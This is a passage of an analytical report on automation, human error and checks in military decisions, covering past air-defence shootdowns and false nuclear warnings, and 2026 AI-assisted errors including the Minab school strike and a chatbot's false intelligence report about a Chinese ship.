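All these differences make errors harder to correct in war. But weapons are expensive, in limited supply and take time to reach their targets, so a runaway exchange is less likely to start in war than in a market, where a program can send thousands of orders a second at almost no cost. The record of market failures is also a poor guide to how often such failures happen, because investigators rarely study the far more numerous days when automated trading goes smoothly.

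The Knight and Anthropic cases apply more directly to armed forces, because neither depended on a rival program's reaction. In both, an organisation failed to notice what its own system was doing. An army could make the same mistake with targeting software, for instance by updating seven of eight servers or by sending warnings to an inbox that nobody reads. Unlike two enemies, the units of one army share a superior who can order the system to stop. But disconnecting is more dangerous for an army than it would have been for Knight, which would have lost a morning's business. A ship that switches off its air defences to look for a software fault cannot use them if a missile arrives during the search.

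## Accidents and near misses before today's AI

Air-defence crews were using fast, partly automated weapons decades before modern AI. Between 1988 and 2024 they shot down two airliners and three allied warplanes in cases that official investigators later reconstructed, sometimes to the second. Two false warnings of nuclear attack and one accidental missile launch did not escalate, because people realised in time that something was wrong or chose not to hit back.

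### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when its radar picked up an aircraft 47 nautical miles away. The aircraft had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that both fighters and airliners used. It flew straight towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. The crew also briefly saw an identification code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

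Iran Air Flight 655 was an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the testimony of the warship's crew with the ship's data tapes. An operator had left his identification equipment set to the airport's range for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from it, so he probably picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner was sending the code the airport tower had assigned it.

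When the airliner was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began calling out that it was descending, as an attacker might. The ship's consoles showed it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the report on without checking his own console, and the large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude. The investigators consulted a psychiatrist and a physiologist, and concluded that the petty officer had probably become so sure the aircraft was an F-14 that he unconsciously changed the data to fit.

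About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Captain Rogers heard of a possible threat only three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided, and he gave most of his attention to the gunboats, which he thought more dangerous. The two missiles hit within a minute of launch and killed all 290 people on board.

Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. His information got worse while he waited. The first false report that the aircraft was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. In the decision-theory examples, by contrast, waiting is worthwhile because better information arrives.

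Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much that report affected the decision to fire. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, while General Crist, who led US forces in the region, thought it might have been. Both considered the decision reasonable given what the crew had told Rogers. They also knew the danger of holding fire. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark, which had not fired in its own defence, and killed 37 sailors.

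This case partly supports the argument for relying on machines. The ship's Aegis combat system worked as designed, and the investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only its data. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a secondary account, the crew of another American ship nearby identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. That crew had much the same radar picture but was not in a gunfight.

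### Two allied jets in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based missile defence system. In its semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each shot, and in its automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado descending towards its base appeared on a Patriot crew's display in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic identification query and got no reply.

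The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes several faults that coincided. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircrew didn't know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture.

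The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the missile they launched killed both airmen instantly. The British inquiry found that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Commanders then kept the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that someone would have to take a second look before any shot. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* how this failed less than two weeks later. Electromagnetic interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". The officer meant only that crews should prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode,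 so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its interceptor searched for the missile, detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and hit it, killing the pilot.

An operator can abort a Patriot interceptor in flight, so the officer still had a short time after the launch to stop it. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not doing so. Hawley thought this was unfair. He believed the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

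The inquiries placed much of the blame on the Army's attitude to automation. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes the classified Army reports on a "blind faith in technology" and on "crews trained to such a limited standard". Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but operators' training did not reflect this. There were also anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, but none ended in a shootdown, and the Army came out of that war more confident in the automatic mode. Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished paper in 1992.

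Patriot also succeeded at missile defense, the job the Army had sent it to do. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none of these missiles caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. When hostile objects are that rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms, as in the earlier radar example. The panel thought largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, and recommended more operator control for crowded skies.

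American Patriot units fired on a target 11 times, and two of those shots (18%) were mistakes, but that was only about one mistaken shot for every 20,000 sorties. The 18% figure is relevant to an officer judging whether to believe a Patriot track, while the rate per sortie is relevant to a pilot judging whether it is safe to fly home.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before units can get that approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. The rule did no harm only because there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept.

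### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Early on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, Iranian air defences were on alert for a counterattack. A Ukrainian airliner had just taken off from Tehran's international airport and was climbing normally, but to an air defence operator near Tehran it seemed to be a target approaching the city from the south-west.

The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) attributes the false direction to a mistake in setting up the missile unit. Its crew had moved it and then failed to realign it with north, so every target appeared 107 degrees away from its true bearing. The report gives these times, accurate to about three seconds:

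- **02:43:56 GMT:** The operator detects the target.
- **02:44:21:** He reports it to the coordination centre, but the message does not get through.
- **02:44:41:** Having heard nothing, he fires.
- **02:44:59:** The missile explodes close to the aircraft.
- **02:45:11:** The target is still flying, so he fires a second missile.

All 176 people on board the Ukrainian flight died. Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* reports that Iranian investigators thought the second missile probably did not affect the aircraft.

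The operator had no authority to fire without an order from the coordination centre. That rule should have stopped him, because the centre had cleared the airliner to depart about 20 minutes earlier. Iran had introduced the clearance procedure that night to keep its air defences from mistaking airliners for attackers. The centre therefore had the information the operator needed, but he did not get it because the message failed.

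The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) accepts that the misalignment and the misidentification probably happened, but rejects Iran's explanation as evasive and incomplete. The unit had been operating for six hours, long enough for someone to notice it was pointing the wrong way. Iran had also put missile units on high alert beside an international airport without closing the airspace or warning airlines. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict Iran's statement that the operator fired without approval. It mainly objects that Iran blamed a junior operator for a danger that senior officials had created.

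### USS Gettysburg

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser Gettysburg in the Red Sea mistook F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman for approaching anti-ship cruise missiles. The Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen, had been firing such missiles at American ships for months. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, the cruiser fired at two of the jets within about a minute.

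Almost every source of information that could have corrected the crew was faulty or out of use. The data link that shares aircraft positions had gone down for about three hours that evening. The system for identifying friendly aircraft was not working either, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know this. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. People on the cruiser also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed.

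The two men in the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. Rescuers picked them up, so the only irreversible loss was the aircraft. The second jet's crew nearly ejected too, but the missile fired at them passed one or two aircraft lengths behind their jet. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", and the strike group's legal adviser noticed friendly symbols on what others had labelled a missile. But the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

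U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when they think something is wrong. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given all the information available to him, a harsher standard than in 1988, when reviewers asked what Captain Rogers had reason to believe.

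The fault in the Gettysburg's identification system also existed on other ships, so a different ship might have made the same mistake on another busy night. A Navy officer told reporters that the fault existed "across the board", and the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis after the incident.

### Two false warnings of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, data from a training scenario, usually said to have been on a tape, got into a live missile-warning computer. Screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces then showed a large-scale Soviet missile attack that was not happening.

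Officers established that the warning was false in about six minutes, out of a missile flight time of half an hour or less. They contacted the satellite and radar stations that would have detected a real attack, and none had seen anything. This check was independent because the stations' readings did not pass through the faulty computer that fed the screens at all three headquarters.

In the meantime the United States had taken only steps it could reverse. Fighters took off, missile crews raised their readiness, and the president's airborne command post left the ground without the president. The Air Force later built a separate test site so that test data could not enter the live system again. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings, and officers again checked the sensors and found no sign of an attack.

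Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had less information. On 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. According to Arab News, he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. Soviet ground radars had not detected any missiles, but could not have done so until several minutes after launch. Petrov reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for rocket flames.

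The small number of missiles suggested a false alarm but did not prove it, because an attacker might open with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. Petrov later said he had not been certain. Unlike the officers in Colorado, he relied mainly on his beliefs about how the enemy would behave, and a false warning of 500 missiles would have matched those beliefs much better.

Nobody can know whether Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear strike, though Arab News states that it did. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His superiors would have had to believe the warning while the ground radars showed nothing, and then persuade the political leadership. His decision saved them from having to make these judgments in a few minutes, at one of the tensest points of the Cold War. Thirty years later he told the BBC that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night" and that nobody would have contradicted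 him if he had passed the warning on.

### A missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 the Pakistani air force tracked a supersonic object that took off in northern India, turned, and crossed the border. It flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan in less than four minutes and crashed near Mian Channu. The object was a BrahMos, a cruise missile that India and Russia developed together. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, but it damaged some property.

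Pakistani officers did not know whether the launch was deliberate. Indian officers could have told them over an existing military hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not informed it promptly. India did not publicly admit that the launch was an accident until two days later, when it blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers for not following standard procedures, so human error was at least part of the cause.

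The missile's flight was too short for the two governments to exchange messages, and the Indian crew did not bring it back after launch. But Pakistan did not have to decide anything in those four minutes. A single missile with no warhead had hit nothing of military value, and no others followed. The two countries were not in a crisis, and a ceasefire on the disputed border in Kashmir had largely held for a year. In Schelling's terms, Pakistan had little to lose by waiting, because its forces were intact and it could retaliate just as well the next day if the launch turned out to be deliberate.

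The accident may still have come closer to provoking retaliation than it appeared. Bloomberg reported at the time that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was amiss. The same accident would have been much harder to recognise in May 2025, when India was deliberately firing BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases.

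### How far the cases show resilience

| Case | Time available | What misled people | What happened to the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 3 min 40 s after the captain heard of the aircraft | A stray F-14 code, then false reports of a descent | The consoles showed a climb, but the captain's adviser did not look |
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Broad criteria and a failed identification system | A delay would probably have corrected the label |
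| F/A-18, 2003 | A few minutes at most | A ballistic missile track caused by interference | A misunderstood order bypassed the "second look" |
| Flight 752, 2020 | 45 seconds from detection to launch | A missile unit 107 degrees out of line | The message to the coordination centre failed |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Two launches within about a minute | Faulty identification system and data link | Nobody ordered a cease-fire for almost five minutes |
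| US warning, 1979 | About 6 minutes to expose the error | Training data in a live computer | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
| Soviet warning, 1983 | Minutes | Sunlight on clouds | The duty officer found five missiles implausible |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Under 4 minutes in Pakistan's airspace, but no deadline for a response | An accidental launch that India did not explain promptly | Pakistan waited |

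One reason for optimism is that every potentially catastrophic error in this table ended without a war. Nuclear forces had several layers of people and sensors between a warning and a launch, and those layers worked in 1979 when the computer failed. People also showed restraint in the cases that ended badly. Captain Rogers let the aircraft come closer than the range at which he had planned to fire, and the Gettysburg's crew did not shoot at the third jet. Organisations also learned afterwards. The US Army changed Patriot's command procedures and began teaching operators to question the system's classifications.

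This interpretation of the nuclear cases is fair, and it gives reason to doubt that one false reading would lead straight to war. But the layers worked under favourable conditions. In 1979 officers could consult sensors that did not share the fault, and in both that case and Pakistan's nothing would launch unless someone ordered it. The air-defence crews also had layers, at least on paper: identification codes, a second look and a rule against firing without approval. By the time the crews fired, each layer had failed or been bypassed, often without their knowledge. An organisation can therefore look resilient in its rules when only one person's judgment can stop a false reading from leading to a launch.

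The lessons did not always last, either. The Patriot-era identification system had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that this had never led to a lasting fix. Two decades later, an identification fault contributed to the loss of the Super Hornet.

More time would probably have saved the Tornado, but extra time helps only if someone gets better information or a reason to look again. The Iranian missile unit stayed misaligned for hours. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, five minutes passed without a cease-fire order, and there was no further damage only because nobody fired again. In the last 20 to 30 seconds that Captain Rogers waited on the Vincennes, he received a false report that the aircraft was descending, though he might have fired without it.

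Human judgment was part of the problem as well as part of the solution. On the Vincennes the computer was right and the people were wrong, while in Petrov's bunker it was the other way round. A rule of always trusting the machine would have failed in one place, and a rule of always trusting the person in the other. (Laboratory studies look at this kind of misplaced trust more systematically.)

### What the record leaves out

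The public record makes air-defence crews look worse than they are, because a mistaken shootdown leaves wreckage, grieving families and often an angry foreign government, while a near miss may leave only a log entry or nothing. If a Patriot crew in 2003 became suspicious of a track and held fire, and the aircraft landed safely, probably no board investigated why. As a result, nobody can calculate what share of errors crews catch.

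For nuclear warnings, the bias is in the opposite direction. If one had led to a nuclear war, there might be few historians left to study it, so the people who can examine the record are those who live where the warnings ended safely. Even without this bias, the absence of a war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose there have been 20 serious false warnings. The chance of getting through all 20 without a war was 98% if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, and 82% if each had a 1 in 100 chance. The absence of a war therefore hardly helps to distinguish between these two risks, although one is ten times the other.

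Governments also keep some of the evidence secret. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified, and the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in its Gettysburg investigation. Only Iran has full access to the witnesses and physical evidence from Flight 752, and Canada accuses it of bulldozing the crash site before investigators arrived. Governments may also be more willing to publish an old error that someone caught than a recent one that nobody caught.

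Crew members' honest accounts can be wrong. Several members of the Vincennes's crew remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired, but the tapes showed it at almost 13,000. The investigators traced one of these memories to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the aircraft was falling towards the sea. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral Crowe first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The plane was actually climbing within the corridor. Without the ship's recorded data, the official account might still be that it was diving.

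## Two AI-assisted operations of 2026: the Minab strike and the Chinese ship

AI had some part in a mistake in two American operations of 2026. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people. That spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report, but officials discovered the error shortly before the operation. Most of what the public knows about either case comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters. Nobody outside the US government can yet compare the participants' memories with the records, as the Vincennes investigators could.

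### How the school stayed on the target list

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The main American targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. Bloomberg published the fullest account of the error in September, citing more than two dozen current and former officials. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises that account, commercial satellite pictures showed new walls and separate entrances by about 2017, and brightly painted buildings, a football field and assembly areas the following year.

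An American analyst noticed some of these changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system separate from the targeting database, where the entry stayed wrong for almost seven more years. The New York Times (2026) suggested in March that this may have been because the Defense Intelligence Agency had long given Iran's navy a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. When the war made the navy a top priority, planners may have needed entries that nobody had had much reason to keep up to date.

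The New York Times had also found that targeting staff relied on satellite pictures about seven years old, which did not show the school. But pictures from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the football field that commercial satellites had already photographed. The staff's pictures may have been older than reported, or they may have shown a school that nobody recognised. Newer pictures would have solved only the first problem.

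Before the launch, the target passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match weapons to targets), lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. If they all started from the same database entry, their agreement proved very little, because one error in that entry could have misled them all.

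Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that a fair amount of public information showed a school at the site. But reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the site's label unless they compared current satellite pictures with older ones. A lawyer who receives a file marked "IRGC facility" can judge whether attacking such a facility would be legal and still miss that the building is something else.

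### What the Maven Smart System did

The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system that brings intelligence from many sources into one program, where staff can also plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and that the software company Palantir replaced it soon afterwards. In the Iran campaign, the military used Maven to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons for them, according to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

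Maven processed the Minab site along with the others and recommended it for the first day of the war. The mistake was already in the database, and no available account shows that the software found the site by itself or changed its classification.

Maven's more important contribution may have been that it gave no warning. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence. This resembles automation bias, except that the staff seem to have trusted the absence of a warning instead of a warning. Suppose 1% of database entries are out of date. If software catches 80% of those, an entry it doesn't flag has only about a 0.2% chance of being out of date. If the software doesn't check for old entries, the chance is still 1%. Someone who wrongly assumes that it catches 80%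 of them will underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data that go into Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users of an AI system can come to expect more from it than the contract promises. Palantir's reply and the officials' account can both be true. If they are, staff relied on the software for a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide, and nobody did the check.

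After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or anything that should rule it out. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that these tools have already found some anomalies. This suggests that the tools work, but also that the database may contain more errors. The tools could have caught the Minab error only with access to recent pictures or to the separate system that held the 2019 note, because the database's own records would have looked consistent with each other.

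News reports disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military used with Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot apparently had no decisive role in choosing the school. The reports may differ partly in wording, since a "point of interest" that planners accept without much checking is much like a target.

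### How much time the reviewers had

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff had worked through the target list beforehand, so this figure does not measure how long they spent reviewing each target. They still had to hurry, because diplomatic negotiations collapsed shortly before the operation and, officials told Bloomberg, more than 1,000 potential targets had to be assessed and approved within days.

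Nobody has published how many people did this work or exactly how long they had. The table shows the time available for each of 1,000 targets if every reviewer worked 12 hours a day without a break and only one person reviewed each target.

| Reviewers | Time per target over two days | Time per target over four days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 29 minutes |
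| 50 | 72 minutes | 144 minutes |

If each target needed review by an imagery specialist, a targeteer and a lawyer from the same pool of 50 people, each reviewer would have 24 minutes per target over two days. That is enough time to read a file carefully but probably not to question everything in it.

The rows for ten reviewers and one reviewer match the size of Central Command's civilian-harm team before and after recent cuts. Such teams map where civilians live and work, and suggest less dangerous ways to carry out a strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for this work by roughly 90%. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Hegseth had asked top commanders about cutting the programme in 2025 and that all of them wanted to keep it intact. By August 2026 the department was considering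 restoring part of it.

No member of the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require a review. If a thorough check takes 20 minutes, ten people could check all 1,000 targets in under four days. One person could check 144 in four days and, choosing files at random, would have about a one in seven chance of checking the school's file.

A much quicker check might have been enough, though. The site had new walls and a football field, which someone could perhaps have noticed by spending two minutes comparing a recent picture with an old one. One person could do that for 1,000 sites in about 33 hours, or just under three 12-hour days. So even the reduced team might have caught the error if somebody had asked it to make this comparison for every target.

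The United States had also largely set its own deadline, since it chose the day the war began. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack without time to plan. A warship's crew may have a minute to decide whether to fire at an approaching missile, whereas a building stays where it is.

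Striking many targets quickly has military advantages. An opening attack does the most damage while the enemy is unprepared, and people and equipment may leave a base once the bombing starts, so a commander who holds back a target until the third day may destroy an empty building. But this is a stronger reason for a large opening attack than for including any particular target in it. If planners had set aside the 50 sites with the oldest pictures for another look, they could still have struck 950 on the first day.

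### The death toll and the official response

Counts of the dead vary. Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children, which would make this the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reproduces the Minab prosecutor's early April count of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Klare reports over 170, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports at least 175. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, but it comes from an official of a country at war with the United States.

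Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces were responsible, according to a Bloomberg account reported by Hindustan Times. President Trump at first blamed Iran. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with American forces. In June Trump said nobody had targeted the school deliberately. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* quotes him as adding, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." In July he told Fox News he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

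In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians, and therefore a war crime. It made the same finding about a strike in Lamerd on the same day, which scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target in Minab, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

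The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, which began in March and which officials say has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the findings until after the November elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained provisions to force the report's release.

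This secrecy affects how far readers can trust the leaked findings. Central Command officials have a reason to blame software, Palantir to blame the data, and opponents of the staff cuts to stress staffing. The old database entry is the best-supported part of the story, because journalists at several outlets reported it separately and commercial satellite pictures show the changes at the site. The claim that staff relied too heavily on Maven is weaker because it rests on officials' descriptions of what other people expected.

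### A chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship

During the same war, a false report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship.

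The error began when a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and gave a wrong answer about what the ship was carrying. The analyst then used AI again to turn that answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

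That second use of AI added no evidence but probably made the claim more believable. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a close Romanian translation of CNN's text, describes the standard report as a kind of document military officials trust. Officers normally assume that an analyst has weighed the evidence behind such a report. Here the format didn't show that anyone had, and its recipients apparently didn't know that a chatbot had supplied the conclusion.

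Armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

Ships carrying parts for nuclear weapons are so rare that, as with the warship's radar contacts, most alarms about them could be false even if the chatbot seldom makes mistakes. The analyst may have had a particular reason to look at this ship, which would make a true alarm more likely. Even so, a claim this unusual needed checking before anyone treated it as fact.

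There was probably enough time for the second look. A cargo ship moving at 28 kilometres an hour takes about 18 hours to cover 500 kilometres, so an hour spent on the original manifest would seldom stop the navy from intercepting it. The aircraft could turn back at any time, and the operation would have become hard to reverse only when armed Americans boarded the ship.

Even a boarding might not have led to war. In 1993 American officials wrongly believed that another Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. Beijing was furious but did not retaliate with force. But China had consented to that search, and an armed boarding during a war with Iran would have been much more dangerous. The Yinhe case also shows that analysts can misjudge a cargo without using chatbots.

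CNN could not establish what the Chinese ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that it is unclear what checks the report went through and whether the analyst noticed the chatbot's error. Neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command in Hawaii, where the underlying intelligence came from, responded to CNN's questions.

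It is unclear who caught the mistake. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts, while other outlets that retell CNN's story refer only to officials. No one has said what made them look again. The United States was lucky if someone merely happened to be curious, whereas a required check before every boarding would be reassuring because it would work the next time as well.

### Why officials caught one error and not the other

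In both cases, people decided to use force. At Minab, they approved the strike without rechecking the evidence that the site was military. With the ship, someone rechecked the evidence while the operation could still be stopped.

| | Minab school | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The building was an IRGC facility | The cargo included nuclear weapons components |
| Origin of the error | A database entry that nobody had updated | A chatbot's reading of a manifest and other intelligence |
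| Part played by AI | Processed and recommended the target; did not flag the old entry | Produced the false claim and helped write it up |
| Number of decisions | More than 1,000 targets in days | One ship |
| Check against the underlying evidence | None that revealed the school | Shortly before the planned boarding |
| Outcome | More than 150 dead | No reported harm |

The number of decisions probably matters a great deal. A plan to board one Chinese ship is likely to get the attention of senior people, who know what could follow if they are wrong. The Minab site was one entry on a list of more than 1,000. Senior officers cannot give each entry that much attention, so they have to rely on the process that produced the list.

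The claim about the ship was also new and startling, whereas the label on the Minab site had been in the database for years and several people had already accepted it. Staff tend to check surprising claims more closely than familiar ones. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it leaves old mistakes in place. A rule requiring staff to review every claim past a certain age would counter the problem, because it doesn't depend on anyone being surprised.

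These are plausible explanations for the different outcomes, but two cases cannot prove them, and these two are a poor sample. The public heard about Minab because many children died, and about the ship because people spoke to CNN. It doesn't hear about most false reports that analysts quickly discard. One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but didn't say how many or how far they got. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million defence personnel used one Pentagon AI service, GenAI.mil, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. With that much use, dangerous errors could happen several times a year even if they were extremely rare per prompt.

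### How much AI, tempo, old data and staffing explain

Removing any one of several causes might have prevented the Minab strike, so the causes do not divide neatly into percentages. There would have been no reason to propose the target if its database entry had been correct. A specialist's review or a recent picture might have led someone to remove it from the list.

Old data can cause such a disaster without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved to the site. This makes it hard to argue that AI was necessary for the error at Minab.

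A simple calculation with invented figures shows how the number of targets and the number of reviewers affect each other. Suppose 0.5% of the entries on a list are out of date in a way that would lead to a wrong strike. A specialist has four 12-hour days to check the list, needs 20 minutes per entry, and catches 80% of the bad entries checked. The calculation ignores all other reviewers.

| Situation | Out-of-date entries | Expected wrong strikes |
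|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets, one specialist | 5 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 targets, one specialist, half as many out-of-date entries | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 targets, ten specialists | 5 | 1.0 |
| 100 targets, one specialist | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 targets, one specialist, software that flags 90% of out-of-date entries and 5% of sound ones | 5 | 1.4 |

Going from 100 targets to 1,000 with one specialist multiplies the wrong strikes by 44, because the longer list contains ten times as many bad entries and the specialist can no longer check most of them. On these assumptions, expanding the target list and cutting reviewers are each more harmful when a force does both at once.

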